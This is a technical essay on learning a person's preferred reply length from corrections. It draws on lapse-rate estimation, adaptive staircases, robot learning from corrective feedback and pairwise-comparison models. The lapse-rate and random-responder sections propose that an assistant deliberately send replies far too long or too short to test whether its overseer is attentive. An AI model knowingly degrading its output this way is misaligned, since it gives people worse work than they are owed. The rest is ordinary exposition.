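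### Estimating the lapse rate along the way

In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Nicolaas Prins tried to replicate the claim that freeing the lapse rate removes the bias, and could not. Systematic errors remained in both the threshold and the slope, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the levels. Adaptive methods concentrate trials on the part of the curve where answers are uncertain, and a lapse there can't be distinguished from an ordinary mistake. Because the data contain so little evidence about the lapse rate, freeing it afterwards may even make the bias worse.

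A method that tried to reduce uncertainty about the lapse rate as well as the threshold would spend many trials on the lapse rate, which is not of interest in itself. Prins's psi-marginal method avoids this. It keeps a probability for every combination of threshold, slope and lapse rate. Like the ordinary Psi method, it presents the level expected to leave the least uncertainty, but it first sums the probabilities over all lapse rates, so that only uncertainty about the threshold and slope counts. It therefore presents a very easy trial only when knowing more about lapses would help to estimate the threshold or slope. The user can treat the slope in the same way, which makes the threshold estimate more precise and the slope estimate less so.

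An assistant that used this method to learn the preferred length would occasionally send a reply that was far too long or too short, to check whether the overseer was paying attention. Prins also suggests estimating a single lapse rate from a person's data across all conditions. Similarly, an assistant could pool an overseer's corrections about length, formality and speed, since a distracted person is probably distracted about all of them. It would then need to send fewer deliberately bad replies.

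Extra parameters take more trials to estimate, however, and simulations have given conflicting results on whether they are worth estimating. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues compared five Bayesian methods, including versions of psi-marginal, with a simpler one that estimated only the threshold and assumed a well-chosen spread. In general, the simpler method had the lowest bias and the highest precision. Chopin and colleagues found instead that psi-marginal and a closely related method did better than the one-parameter method. The disagreement may come from the choice of spread. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues had tuned theirs to measurements of people doing the same task, which an assistant would not have for a new overseer.

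Neither ranking shows how well psi-marginal handles lapses. Chopin and colleagues' version averaged over slopes but fixed the lapse rate at 1.75%, while the simulated observers lapsed on 0.5% to 3.5% of trials. They note that the method with levels fixed in advance would have been less biased if the fit had let the lapse rate vary.

### Overseers who answer at random

In the extreme case, every answer is a lapse. Chopin and colleagues simulated people who answered at random throughout a test of depth perception. For each method, they counted the misses, which were the cases where it reported a measurable threshold for one of these simulated people.

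When the methods assumed that performance rises steadily with the level, all of them missed at most about 1% of random responders. The versions that allowed performance to rise and then fall did very differently from one another:

| Method | Random responders missed |
|---|---|
| Levels fixed in advance | 56% to 63% |
| Psi and psi-grid | 21% to 34% |
| Psi-marginal, psi-marg-grid and ZEST | about 4% after 60 trials, 1% after 90, 0.15% after 120 |

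Psi-grid concentrates its search on a shrinking range of candidates, psi-marg-grid combines that with psi-marginal, and ZEST is the one-parameter method. The miss rates are probably higher because a curve that can fall back to chance can fit many more patterns of random answers. Earlier simulations showed why an assistant might want such a curve for an overseer who mistakes a 1,500-word reply for a report. The same flexibility makes it easier to find a preference in noise, at least in a short series.

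A plain staircase has no built-in way to detect random answers. If the overseer picks "shorter" and "longer" at random, the length wanders, and after 100 steps of 20 words it is typically about 200 words from where it began. About half the answers produce reversals, so averaging the lengths at the reversals still gives an estimate in words. The wandering is a warning sign, because with an attentive overseer the length has a standard deviation of only about 22 words. But the length would also wander if the overseer's target were moving quickly.

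Easy trials give a clearer test. Manning and colleagues included 16 trials with an obvious speed difference in each of three procedures, which they gave to 70 children aged six to nine and 19 adults. Just over half of the participants made no mistakes on these trials. The youngest children made the most mistakes, and the mistakes occurred throughout the session, so discarding the first few trials would not have removed them. The researchers doubled the error rate to estimate the lapse rate, because a random answer is right half the time. The measure is coarse, since one mistake in 16 gives an estimated lapse rate of 12.5%.

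An assistant could do the same with replies of 50 and 400 words in random order. It needs both lengths because an overseer who always said "shorter" would pass a test made up only of long replies. A random responder gets five such checks right with probability 1/32, or 3%, but an overseer who flips a coin on 10% of answers gets all five right only 77% of the time. With ten checks and one mistake allowed, 1% of random responders and 91% of these mildly distracted overseers pass. That is a fairly good test, but it requires the assistant to give ten replies that are too short or too long.

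### Following a target that moves

Suppose the overseer is attentive but gradually comes to prefer shorter replies, so that the target falls by v words with every correction. A fixed-step staircase keeps pace once its average move matches the target's:

δ(2F − 1) = v

With steps of 10 words and a target that falls by 2 words per correction, F has to be 0.60 for the staircase to keep pace. F reaches that value about 8 words above the target, so replies average about 8 words too long for as long as the drift continues. If the target falls by more than the step size δ per correction, the staircase cannot keep up.

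Larger steps shorten this lag but increase the scatter. The last column of the table combines the two as a root-mean-square error.

| Step size (words) | Average lag (words) | Scatter around the average (words) | Typical total error (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 | 4 | 22 | 22 |

For small steps the lag is about 2sv/δ and the variance is δs, so the total error is smallest when

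δ = 2(sv²)^(1/3)

The best step here is about 8.6 words. A target that moved eight times as fast would need steps only four times as large. For a slow drift of a tenth of a word per correction, the best step is 1.2 words, but a staircase with steps that small would need at least 170 corrections to come down from 400 words. It makes sense to start with large steps and shrink them to a minimum size that depends on how fast the overseer's wishes are likely to change.

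Steps that shrink with no minimum size eventually become too small to follow a drifting target. With steps of 40/n words, every step after the twentieth is smaller than 2 words. Even if the level is right at that point and every later answer is correct, it can fall by only 64 words over the next 80 corrections, while the target falls by 160. Levitt points out that the advice to shrink the steps assumes a fixed curve, and that a drifting observer may require a rule that can also enlarge them, such as one that Taylor and Creelman proposed in 1967. Levitt also used up-down rules to measure how precisely listeners located a sound from left to right while their sense of the midpoint drifted. Preliminary studies suggested that the accuracy of such tracking depends on the step size, the speed of the drift and how predictable the drift is. The first two also determine the error in the formula above.

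Drift also limits how many past answers are worth averaging. If the target moves 2 words per correction, an average over the last 100 answers is about 100 words out of date, because it describes the target as it was about 50 corrections ago. The best average at that speed uses only about the last nine answers, and is no more accurate than the latest level of a staircase with a well-chosen step. If the target moves a tenth of a word per correction, the best average uses about 70 answers, so averaging is still worthwhile.

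### Change of mind or noise?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how much people's stated preferences change within days, using a much weightier decision than the length of a reply. Participants read descriptions of two imaginary kidney patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. There were up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled to keep people from recognising them.

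Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. On average, they gave their less common answer on 6% to 20% of repeated presentations, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Lapses alone would not produce that pattern, because answers given without regard to the patients should be equally unstable for every comparison. A psychometric function predicts the extra instability in hard cases, which fall near its 50% point.

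Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons and on how well their session models agreed. Neural networks trained on individual participants' choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points. In the unstable group, a network trained on one session also got worse as more questions passed, and the decline was significant for three of the four training sessions.

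The study's participants were members of the public comparing patients, with no actual kidney to allocate, so its percentages don't estimate how often an overseer would waver about 200 words. But the study does show why a learner can't assume that a reversed answer means the overseer's target has moved. An overseer whose target stays at 200 words will give two different answers about the same 220-word reply 39% of the time. If the target moves to 240 words between the two answers, they will differ 61% of the time, only about one and a half times as often. For a shift of 20 words to equal two standard errors, the assistant needs about 32 well-placed answers before the shift and 32 after it, and a shift of 10 words takes four times as many. The target also has to stay the same within each batch.

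In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011) found in simulations that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow when observers' behaviour changes during a test, and that collecting more trials does not correct them. They offer an adjustment that widens the intervals. Without it, an assistant comparing this week's estimate with last week's could mistake ordinary fluctuation for a new preference.

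Repeating questions both within and between sessions would help to separate noise from real change. Disagreement within a session is mostly noise, while additional disagreement between sessions points to a change. Even a real change may not be one the assistant should follow. The participants with consistent answers in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A learner should prefer the early answers in the first case and the late ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot reveal which it was, and that people would have to give their reasons. Similarly, if an overseer has begun to say "shorter" to 200-word replies, the assistant could ask whether they want shorter replies from now on or are in a hurry today.

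## Experiments with machines corrected by people

When an overseer says "shorter" about a 400-word reply, an assistant can treat the correction as an order and make its next reply one step shorter. It can also keep the correction as evidence that the target is below 400 words, and choose the next length from those that remain possible. Staircase methods use each answer as an order to move, while bisection and curve fitting use the answers as evidence. Engineers have built both types of learner and let people correct them. Most of these learners controlled robots or simulated vehicles, so the corrections were pushes to the left or right rather than requests for fewer words.

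### Obeying each correction

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) in 2015. A person watches a machine act and, when an action looks wrong, presses a key to increase or decrease it. Each dimension of the action, such as steering or braking, has its own signal h, which is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 if the person gives no correction. The designer chooses an error size e in advance, and the machine changes its action in the direction of h × e.

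The size of the change also depends on a model of the person's past advice. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the rule. For an assistant that writes only one kind of reply, it reduces to two lines:

H(new) = H + β(h − H)

x(next) = x + (|H(new)| + c) × e × h

H is a running average of the advice, β sets how fast old advice fades, and the constant c stops the step from shrinking to zero. Repeated advice in one direction pushes H towards +1 or −1 and enlarges the step, while alternating advice keeps H near zero and so keeps the step small.

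This is a staircase with an adaptive step. With e = 40 words, β = 0.3, c = 0.1 and a first reply of 400 words, six consecutive corrections of "shorter" cut 16, 24, 30, 34, 37 and 39 words, which brings the reply to 218 words. A seventh brings it to 178. If the overseer then says "longer", the next step is only 18 words, and strict alternation from there would reduce the steps to about 11 words. The steps can grow again if the target moves, which Levitt thought might be necessary when an observer drifts. But the length never settles completely, because the steps have a minimum size.

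Unlike a laboratory staircase, COACH lets the person stay silent, so the machine may stop anywhere in the indecision zone. It also learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a correction in one bend of the road changes the steering in similar bends. An assistant built this way could learn different lengths for emails and reports and still apply a correction of one email to the next.

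The original COACH needed a designer to choose the features that describe a situation. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced them with a deep network that could learn from camera images. In their version, D-COACH, each correction produces a label:

label = action + h × e

The network trains towards the label, stores it in a buffer, and regularly retrains on random samples from the buffer. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) write in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* that the buffer replaces the model of past advice. The error size in the 2018 experiments was 1, half the full steering range. Each update moved the network only part of the way to the label, so the real step also depended on the learning rate.

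To test the buffer, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a simulated teacher, a trained policy that compared its own action with the learner's and returned the sign of the difference. In psychophysical terms, this teacher had a spread of zero and an error rate that the researchers could set. A network with a buffer learned more when 20% of the corrections were wrong than a network without a buffer did when all of them were right. This is good evidence for keeping a record of corrections, but it doesn't show how the learner would perform with a person who is unsure near the target, because the simulated teacher could always detect which way the action should change.

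Ten people also taught the network, but less successfully than an error-free simulated teacher. One experienced teacher corrected a simulated racing car for about 75 minutes. After this training, the car averaged 903 in repeated tests on 100 random tracks. That is just above the 900 that counts as solving the task, and better than most reinforcement-learning results at the time. These scores measure how well the car drove, not how closely its steering matched what the teacher wanted.

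The 2018 method required the person to record demonstrations before making corrections. The 2019 version dropped this stage and learned to process the images during the corrections. Ten people taught both versions in 20-minute sessions. With the 2019 version, they needed about 45% less time to reach a given score for the racing car and more than 80% less for a small simulated robot on a road. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues found that both versions progressed similarly once the corrections began, so most of the time saved came from skipping the demonstrations.

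### When old corrections mislead

A stored label is an improvement only on the action it corrected. If the overseer says "shorter" to a 400-word reply, training on a label of 360 words shortens the replies, as asked. Once replies are down to 220 words, retraining on the same label makes them longer, which the overseer never asked for. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to D-COACH, which two of them had helped create. They point out that D-COACH has to keep its buffer small to avoid outdated labels, and so learns less from each correction.

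Old labels can slow a learner down. Suppose the assistant fits reply length by least squares, giving all its labels equal weight, so that its next reply has their average length. After n corrections the length is x. If the overseer says "shorter" again, the new label is x − 40, and the new average is x − 40/(n + 1). The steps are therefore 40, 20, 13.3 words and so on, the same as in the Robbins–Monro rule, and going from 400 words to 200 again takes 83 corrections. If the assistant kept only its ten latest labels, the steps would level off at about 7 words.

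Near the target, the same averaging cancels out noise. A large buffer therefore slows the learner's approach but steadies the learner once it arrives, which may be one reason the buffer helped so much when a fifth of the advice was wrong. A real network fits its labels only partly and shares them between situations, so these numbers illustrate the effect rather than predict it.

Learners can deal with outdated labels in several ways. Wout and colleagues overwrite the most similar stored action when the learner already has enough data about the situation. This amounts to running a separate staircase for each kind of situation and discarding the earlier levels. Batched D-COACH, a later variant of D-COACH, trains a second network to predict which correction the person would give to any action, then recomputes the labels from the current policy.

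Li and colleagues instead treat each correction as evidence about a set of actions rather than a single label. In the simplest version of their method, CLIC, every action closer to the label than to the original action counts as acceptable. If an overseer says "shorter" to a 400-word reply and the label is 360 words, any length below 380 is acceptable. This includes a 220-word reply, so the old correction no longer pulls the length back up. But if the overseer wanted 390 words, the method would exclude that target, so the assumed step has to be small.

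For actions with several dimensions, CLIC can narrow the acceptable set to a cone around the direction of the correction. Training then shifts the policy's probability into the set. The set's boundary is a logistic curve, so an action just outside it loses only part of its weight. Li and colleagues prove that in a single situation the overlap of all these sets eventually contains only optimal actions. The proof requires the policy to keep trying actions from the overlap, the teacher to correct bad actions at least sometimes, and every set to include an optimal action. It does not establish how many corrections are needed, and a badly mistaken correction can violate the last condition.

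They tested the method on four simulated robot tasks. The teacher was a program that gave the exact direction of improvement whenever the robot's action was far enough from the program's own. The table gives the success rates at the end of training.

| Task | Batched D-COACH | CLIC, simple policy | CLIC, flexible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Put a nut on a square peg | 24% | 7% | 94% |
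| Move a can to a bin | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 12% | 92% | 96% |
| Average | 39% | 65% | 93% |

The simple policy, like D-COACH's, gives one action for each situation, while the flexible policy can represent several good actions. The closest comparison is therefore 65% against 39%. On the peg task, though, the simple policy did worse with sets than with labels. The flexible policy depended on the sets, since the same kind of policy succeeded at most 40% of the time on any task when Li and colleagues trained it on exact labels. The results don't show how much harm outdated labels do, because batched D-COACH already recomputes them.

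The best cone width depended on how accurate the corrections were. On the peg task, with corrections 45 degrees off, the success rate fell when the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because it could then exclude the right action. With accurate corrections, the rate fell when the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because each correction then ruled out too little. An assistant faces the same choice when it decides how much to conclude from a single request for something shorter.

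Li and colleagues also had people correct real robots. In one task, a robot arm had to catch a ball swinging on a string, which was too fast for the teacher to demonstrate. The teacher instead gave directions for the arm and the gripper separately. After 74 minutes of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts. In a pouring task, the teacher began by taking over the controls and switched to directions at episode 16, when the movements needed only small adjustments. This switch resembles Cornsweet's advice to start with large steps and finish with small ones. The success rate rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. Neither task included another method for comparison.

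### Cutting down the possibilities

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) use corrections purely as evidence and give a bound on how many their method needs. Their robot plans each movement by minimising a weighted sum of features such as joint angles and effort. The person has r weights in mind but cannot state them, so the target is r numbers instead of one. The robot moves according to its current guess at the weights, and the person pushes it in some direction.

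The method assumes only that a small push in the direction of the correction would lower the cost under the person's own weights. Because the cost is a weighted sum, this assumption gives a linear inequality, which places the person's weights on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). The planned movement is already the best one for the robot's current guess at the weights, so a tiny push makes no difference to the cost under that guess. The boundary therefore passes through the guess, and each correction cuts the remaining region of possible weights in two at that point.

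With a single weight, the robot could halve the interval each time by guessing its midpoint. With several weights, the person's push determines the angle of the cut, and a cut through a guess near the edge of the region might remove very little. Jin and colleagues therefore fit the largest ellipsoid inside the region and use its centre as the next guess. They cite a theorem that a cut through this centre removes at least 1/r of the volume, whatever its angle, where r is the number of weights.

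The number of corrections follows from this. Suppose each weight starts between −R and R, so that the region has volume (2R)^r. The robot stops when the volume is at most (2ε)^r, the volume of a cube with sides of 2ε. After k corrections the volume is at most (1 − 1/r)^k × (2R)^r. Setting this equal to (2ε)^r and taking logarithms gives

K = r log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

For four weights and R/ε = 50, the bound is 4 × 3.912/0.288 = 54.4, so 55 corrections are enough. For 20 weights, 1,526 are enough. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, r, because each cut is guaranteed to remove only 1/r of the volume and there are r dimensions to shrink.

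Jin and colleagues mention that the guess could instead be the region's centre of gravity, in which case each cut leaves at most 63% of the volume. The table compares the resulting bounds with the number of answers needed to halve the range of each weight separately.

| Number of weights | Centre of the ellipsoid | Centre of gravity | Each weight separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 35 | 24 |
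| 20 | 1,526 | 171 | 120 |

The centre of gravity takes more computing, so they chose the ellipsoid. For an assistant, the overseer's patience is probably scarcer than computing time. Asking about one weight at a time needs the fewest answers, but it works only if the person can judge each weight in isolation. Someone watching a robot arm sees the movement rather than the weights.

A small volume does not guarantee that the guess is close to the target. With four weights and ε = 0.1, the robot stops at a volume of 0.0016. A cube of that volume has sides of 0.2, but a region 5 units long and 0.07 wide in the other three directions has about the same volume. Such a region could arise if the person never corrected anything that depended on one of the weights, and the guess could then be several units off on that weight. Jin and colleagues treat ε as an indication of the distance to the target,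 and the weights did converge in their simulations, but the bound applies only to the volume.

The bound also assumes that every correction is right. The robot never restores what it has cut away, so even rare wrong cuts would probably remove the true weights eventually, as in the survival calculation for lapses. Jin and colleagues allow for noise by averaging several corrections of the same movement before each cut. For the 200-word overseer, the majority of five answers would be right 99% of the time about a 240-word reply, but only 72% of the time about a 210-word reply. Averaging therefore protects early cuts better than late ones, and it uses five answers per cut.

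### Directions against amounts

Earlier robots had learned from magnitude corrections, in which both the size and direction of the push matter. Jin and colleagues argue that the size is hard to get right because, near the desired movement, only a small push is an improvement and a larger one overshoots, whereas half of all possible directions are always valid.

The first comparison of the methods used a simulated pendulum and a program that always pushed in the right direction. With the largest of three push sizes, the magnitude method learned fast, but its error rose sharply after about 30 corrections. With the smallest, about a third smaller than the largest, it learned slowly but stayed stable. A fixed-step staircase has the same trade-off between speed and scatter. The cutting-plane method found the true weights in about 20 corrections at every push size, and the right movement in about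 ten.

With the two larger push sizes, the magnitude method settled on weights that differed from the true ones but produced nearly the same movement. A person who watches only the movement may therefore never give the corrections that would distinguish the two sets of weights. This does no harm until the robot faces a situation in which the two sets produce different movements.

Seventeen volunteers then played two computer games with each method. In one they taught a robot arm to reach around an obstacle, and in the other a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, to fly through a gate. The learner had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Players pressed keys to push the machine, and in the magnitude version, how long they held a key set the size of the push. Each player played five rounds per method in each game, with at most 20 corrections per round for the arm and 15 for the quadrotor.

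| | Arm, directions | Arm, amounts | Quadrotor, directions | Quadrotor, amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 98% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference of 0.2 failed rounds in the quadrotor game. In one player's round of that game, the first guess for the weight on the quadrotor's height was 0, within a possible range of −8 to 8. After the player pressed "up" twice during the first flight, the guess moved to −3.99. One press of "down" on the next flight moved it back to −1.89. After two sideways corrections, the quadrotor flew through the gate.

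The large gap between three and twelve corrections doesn't show that directions contain more information than amounts. An amount includes a direction, so it should contain more information than a direction alone, as in Kipnis and Duchi's calculation. The magnitude learner changed its weights in proportion to the latest correction and kept no list of earlier ones, while the cutting-plane learner kept every cut. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the better record. A fairer test would give the same learner both kinds of correction and let it account for badly chosen amounts.

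Success in the games was also easier than finding an exact target, because any path that avoided the obstacle counted. Three or four corrections were enough, so the players could stop long before the weights had converged. Likewise, an overseer who would accept anything from 150 to 250 words might need only a few corrections, while one who wanted exactly 200 would need many more.

In a final test, one person new to the work practised in the game and then taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate. The first flight passed the gate on the right and the second was too low. On the third, an emergency stop prevented a collision with the left pillar, but the person had already pressed a key, and that correction counted. The fourth flight succeeded. Needing only three corrections is impressive for a real machine, but one run by one person is little evidence of how reliable the method is.

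### Searching for a picture

People can also correct search results. *WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) describes a system for someone who has a particular picture in mind, such as a photo of a pair of shoes. The user looks at an image from the results and asks for something like it, but "sportier" or "less shiny". The system has already learned to rank pictures by each of these attributes from pairs of images that people had compared.

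Discarding every shoe on the wrong side of an answer could remove the right shoe for good, because the system only predicts how sporty a shoe looks and the user may see it differently. Kovashka and colleagues instead estimate how likely each image is to satisfy each request and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. In their basic experiments, they just counted the requests that an image satisfied. An image that violates one request drops in the ranking but can rise again. Strict cuts would be fast, since 14 answers could single out one shoe among the 14,658 in the largest collection if each answer halved the collection.

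In one version the system chooses the questions. For each attribute, it starts with the image in the middle of the ranking for that attribute and can ask whether the target has more, less or an equal amount of it. "More" or "less" moves the next question about that attribute to the middle of the upper or lower half, while "equally" ends the questions about it. At each turn, the system asks about the attribute for which an answer should most reduce its uncertainty. This is bisection on several scales at once, except that the answers rerank the images without eliminating any.

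The researchers chose a random target image for each search so they could measure how high the system ranked it. They compared requests for more or less of an attribute with conventional feedback, in which the user marks images as similar or dissimilar to the target. Over 50 searches in each of three collections, the target rose in the ranking faster with attribute requests for shoes and outdoor scenes. For faces the advantage was slight, probably because marking another photograph of the same person as similar already helps a lot. The searches usually stabilised after two to ten rounds.

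A program gave the answers in these searches, using the same attribute predictions that the system used to rank the images. The researchers added random noise to imitate human uncertainty, but a real user's idea of "sporty" may differ consistently from the prediction. The searches are therefore better evidence that directions carry useful information than that the system works for people who see the attributes differently.

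### Correcting length and formality together

None of these learners was a language model, so any lessons for an assistant that people correct with "shorter" or "more formal" are inferences. One is that the assistant may learn traits the correction didn't address. If an overseer says "shorter" about a formal 300-word reply, an assistant could rewrite it in 260 words and store the result as an example to copy. It would then also learn to copy the formality, which the overseer hadn't mentioned and might dislike.

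Li and colleagues tested a similar case with two robot arms lifting an object together, where the simulated teacher corrected only one arm at a time. A method that copied the whole corrected action, including the uncorrected arm, succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 99% for CLIC with the flexible policy. The difference is modest, but this teacher corrected both arms during training, whereas an overseer who cared only about length might never undo the unwanted lesson about formality.

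Designers can also link quantities on purpose. In the 2018 racing experiments of Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, pressing "left" both steered the car left and made it accelerate less, because drivers usually slow down for bends. This made teaching easier for people. An assistant's developers might similarly make "more formal" add 20 words, because they think polite replies need to be longer. If the overseer disagreed, five requests for more formality would make the replies 100 words too long, and the overseer would need further corrections to shorten them.

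Sometimes the overseer's preference for one quantity depends on another. Suppose formality runs from 1 to 10, and the overseer wants level 3 and 200 words but would accept 20 extra words for each additional level. An assistant that starts at level 6 and learns the length first will settle near 260 words. If it then learns to write at level 3, its replies will be 60 words too long, even though every correction was right at the time. A second round of length corrections would fix this. The assistant could avoid much of that work by storing each reply's formality with the correction and fitting a model in which the preferred length depends on formality.

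Learning more qualities takes more answers. If an assistant needs 100 well-placed answers to locate a preferred length to within 4 words, it needs about 500 to locate five unrelated qualities with comparable precision, because it learns nothing about the other four from an answer about length. Few overseers would give that many. The assistant could need fewer if it chose its questions as WhittleSearch does, asking about the quality it is least sure of and skipping those the overseer has already called about right.

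## Directional corrections and pairwise comparisons: the theory

The theory of pairwise comparisons, which most preference training uses as its signal, is older than the staircase method. The models come from psychologists and computer scientists. The figures for the 200-word overseer are calculated from those models, and any application to a real assistant is an inference.

### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

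L. L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that people can compare but no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Each specimen has some amount of the quality, which is its place on what Thurstone called the psychological continuum. He called a person's reaction to the specimen's excellence the discriminal process, and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next, so the same person may prefer specimen A today and specimen B tomorrow.

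In the simplest version of the law, the reactions to all specimens vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between two reactions then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the chance that A seems better than B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average reactions, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If A lies one σ above B, people choose A 76% of the time. A researcher can also infer the distances between specimens from the percentages.

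The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Each output has a utility u, a number for how good the person finds it, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

A difference of 1 in utility gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The difference u_A − u_B is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's. Developers who train language models on comparisons commonly fit this formula by training a second model to score outputs so that the scores predict people's choices.

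### A comparison is a correction at the midpoint

A reply can be too long or too short, whereas handwriting can't be too good. The ideal point model covers attributes like reply length. It assumes that a person likes an item less the further it lies from their ideal point (*As you like it*, 2018). For reply length, the ideal point is the target θ.

Suppose the overseer chooses between a 150-word reply and a 250-word reply that are otherwise equally good. If the overseer makes no mistakes, choosing the 150-word reply means the target is closer to 150 than to 250, and so below 200. The assistant would learn the same from the correction "shorter" about a 200-word reply. For any two lengths a < b, choosing a means the target is below the midpoint m = (a + b)/2. An assistant could therefore run a staircase on comparisons by moving the midpoint down after each choice of the shorter reply and up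 after each choice of the longer one.

When outputs differ in several qualities, the midpoint becomes a boundary halfway between the two outputs. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) treats each comparison as noisy evidence of which side of that boundary the person's ideal point is on. The cutting-plane method for robots draws the same kind of boundary from a push.

The equivalence assumes that the overseer minds 50 words too many exactly as much as 50 too few. Suppose instead that the target is 210 words and each extra word is twice as annoying as each missing one. A 150-word reply is 60 words short, for an annoyance of 60, and a 250-word reply is 40 words over, for an annoyance of 80. The overseer picks the 150-word reply, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the target is below 200, the midpoint of the pair. A correction would have avoided this error, because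 the same overseer would call a 200-word reply too short. When the two replies are 100 words apart, the overseer is equally likely to pick either one at a midpoint of 193 words. When they are 20 words apart, that midpoint is 207, which is closer to the target, but overseers find close pairs harder to judge.

### Precision when the overseer misjudges length

The number of comparisons the assistant needs depends on why the overseer makes mistakes. Mistakes may arise because the perceived length of each reply varies with standard deviation σ and the remembered target varies with standard deviation τ. To give a directional correction, the overseer compares one perceived length with the remembered target, so the noise has variance σ² + τ².

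In a comparison, the overseer picks whichever reply seems nearer to the remembered target. If the two replies are far apart and lie on either side of the target, the choice depends on whether the midpoint of their perceived lengths is above or below the remembered target. Averaging the two perceived lengths partly cancels their errors, so the midpoint has variance (σ² + σ²)/4, or σ²/2. Adding the variance of the remembered target, τ², gives a total of σ²/2 + τ².

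The number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the noise. If σ and τ are both 24 words, the noise has a standard deviation of 34 words for a correction, which matches the 200-word overseer, and 29 words for a comparison. A hundred comparisons then give the same precision as 133 corrections. The advantage of comparisons grows to a factor of two if the overseer remembers the target perfectly, and disappears if all the noise is in the overseer's memory of the target.

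But 100 comparisons also require the overseer to read 200 replies. Under this model, comparisons give at most as much information per reply read as corrections do, and in the example the overseer would have to read 50% more replies to give the same information. The added burden may be even greater in everyday use, where the overseer needed one reply anyway and reads the second only to make the comparison.

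When the two replies have similar lengths, the overseer may also mistake which one is longer. The chance of choosing the shorter reply is then

1/2 + (2p − 1)(q − 1/2)

where p is the chance that the shorter reply also looks shorter, and q is the chance that the perceived midpoint is above the remembered target. If the overseer cannot tell the lengths apart at all, p is one half and the choice is a coin flip wherever the target is. With the same noise as before, a pair 100 words apart loses almost nothing. A pair 50 words apart carries about as much Fisher information as one correction, and a pair 20 words apart about a quarter as much. People who see two replies side by side may notice the longer one more reliably than this calculation assumes, which would make the loss smaller.

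### Precision under the Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two replies matters even more. Suppose the utility of x words is −β(x − θ)², so that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the target. Subtracting the utility of b from the utility of a gives the log-odds of choosing the shorter reply:

β(b − θ)² − β(a − θ)² = 2β(b − a)(m − θ)

This is a logistic function of the midpoint, with its 50% point at the target and a spread of 1/(2β(b − a)). Halving the gap between the replies doubles the spread, which cuts the information in each answer to a quarter. The assistant therefore learns almost nothing from very close pairs. If β is 1/4,000, a pair 100 words apart has a spread of 20 words, the same as the overseer's corrections. A pair 20 words apart has a spread of 100 words, so it takes 25 such comparisons to match one correction.

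This is a reason for caution when developers convert corrections into comparison data. Suppose the overseer says "shorter" about a 200-word reply, and the assistant stores this as a preference for 180 words over 200. The midpoint of that pair is 190, so the stored preference implies a target below 190, but the overseer only said that it was below 200. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference would also be weak evidence, because the two lengths are so close. A preference for 150 words over 250 would represent the correction better, although the overseer never saw either reply.

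### Telling the two models apart

The models' predictions differ most for pairs that are very far apart. The table shows the information in each answer for pairs centred on the 200-word target, relative to the information from a pair 100 words apart. The last two columns give the chance that the overseer picks the shorter reply when the pair is centred on 220 words.

| Gap between the replies (words) | Information, noisy perception | Information, Bradley–Terry | Picks shorter, noisy perception | Picks shorter, Bradley–Terry |
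|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 61% | 55% |
| 50 | 74% | 25% | 72% | 62% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| 200 | 101% | 400% | 75% | 88% |

If noisy perception causes the overseer's mistakes, widening the gap between replies beyond 100 words doesn't make the choices more consistent, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model they keep getting more consistent as the gap grows. An assistant's developers could test this by offering replies of 170 and 270 words in some trials and 120 and 320 in others, and checking whether the overseer picks the shorter reply more often when the gap is wider.

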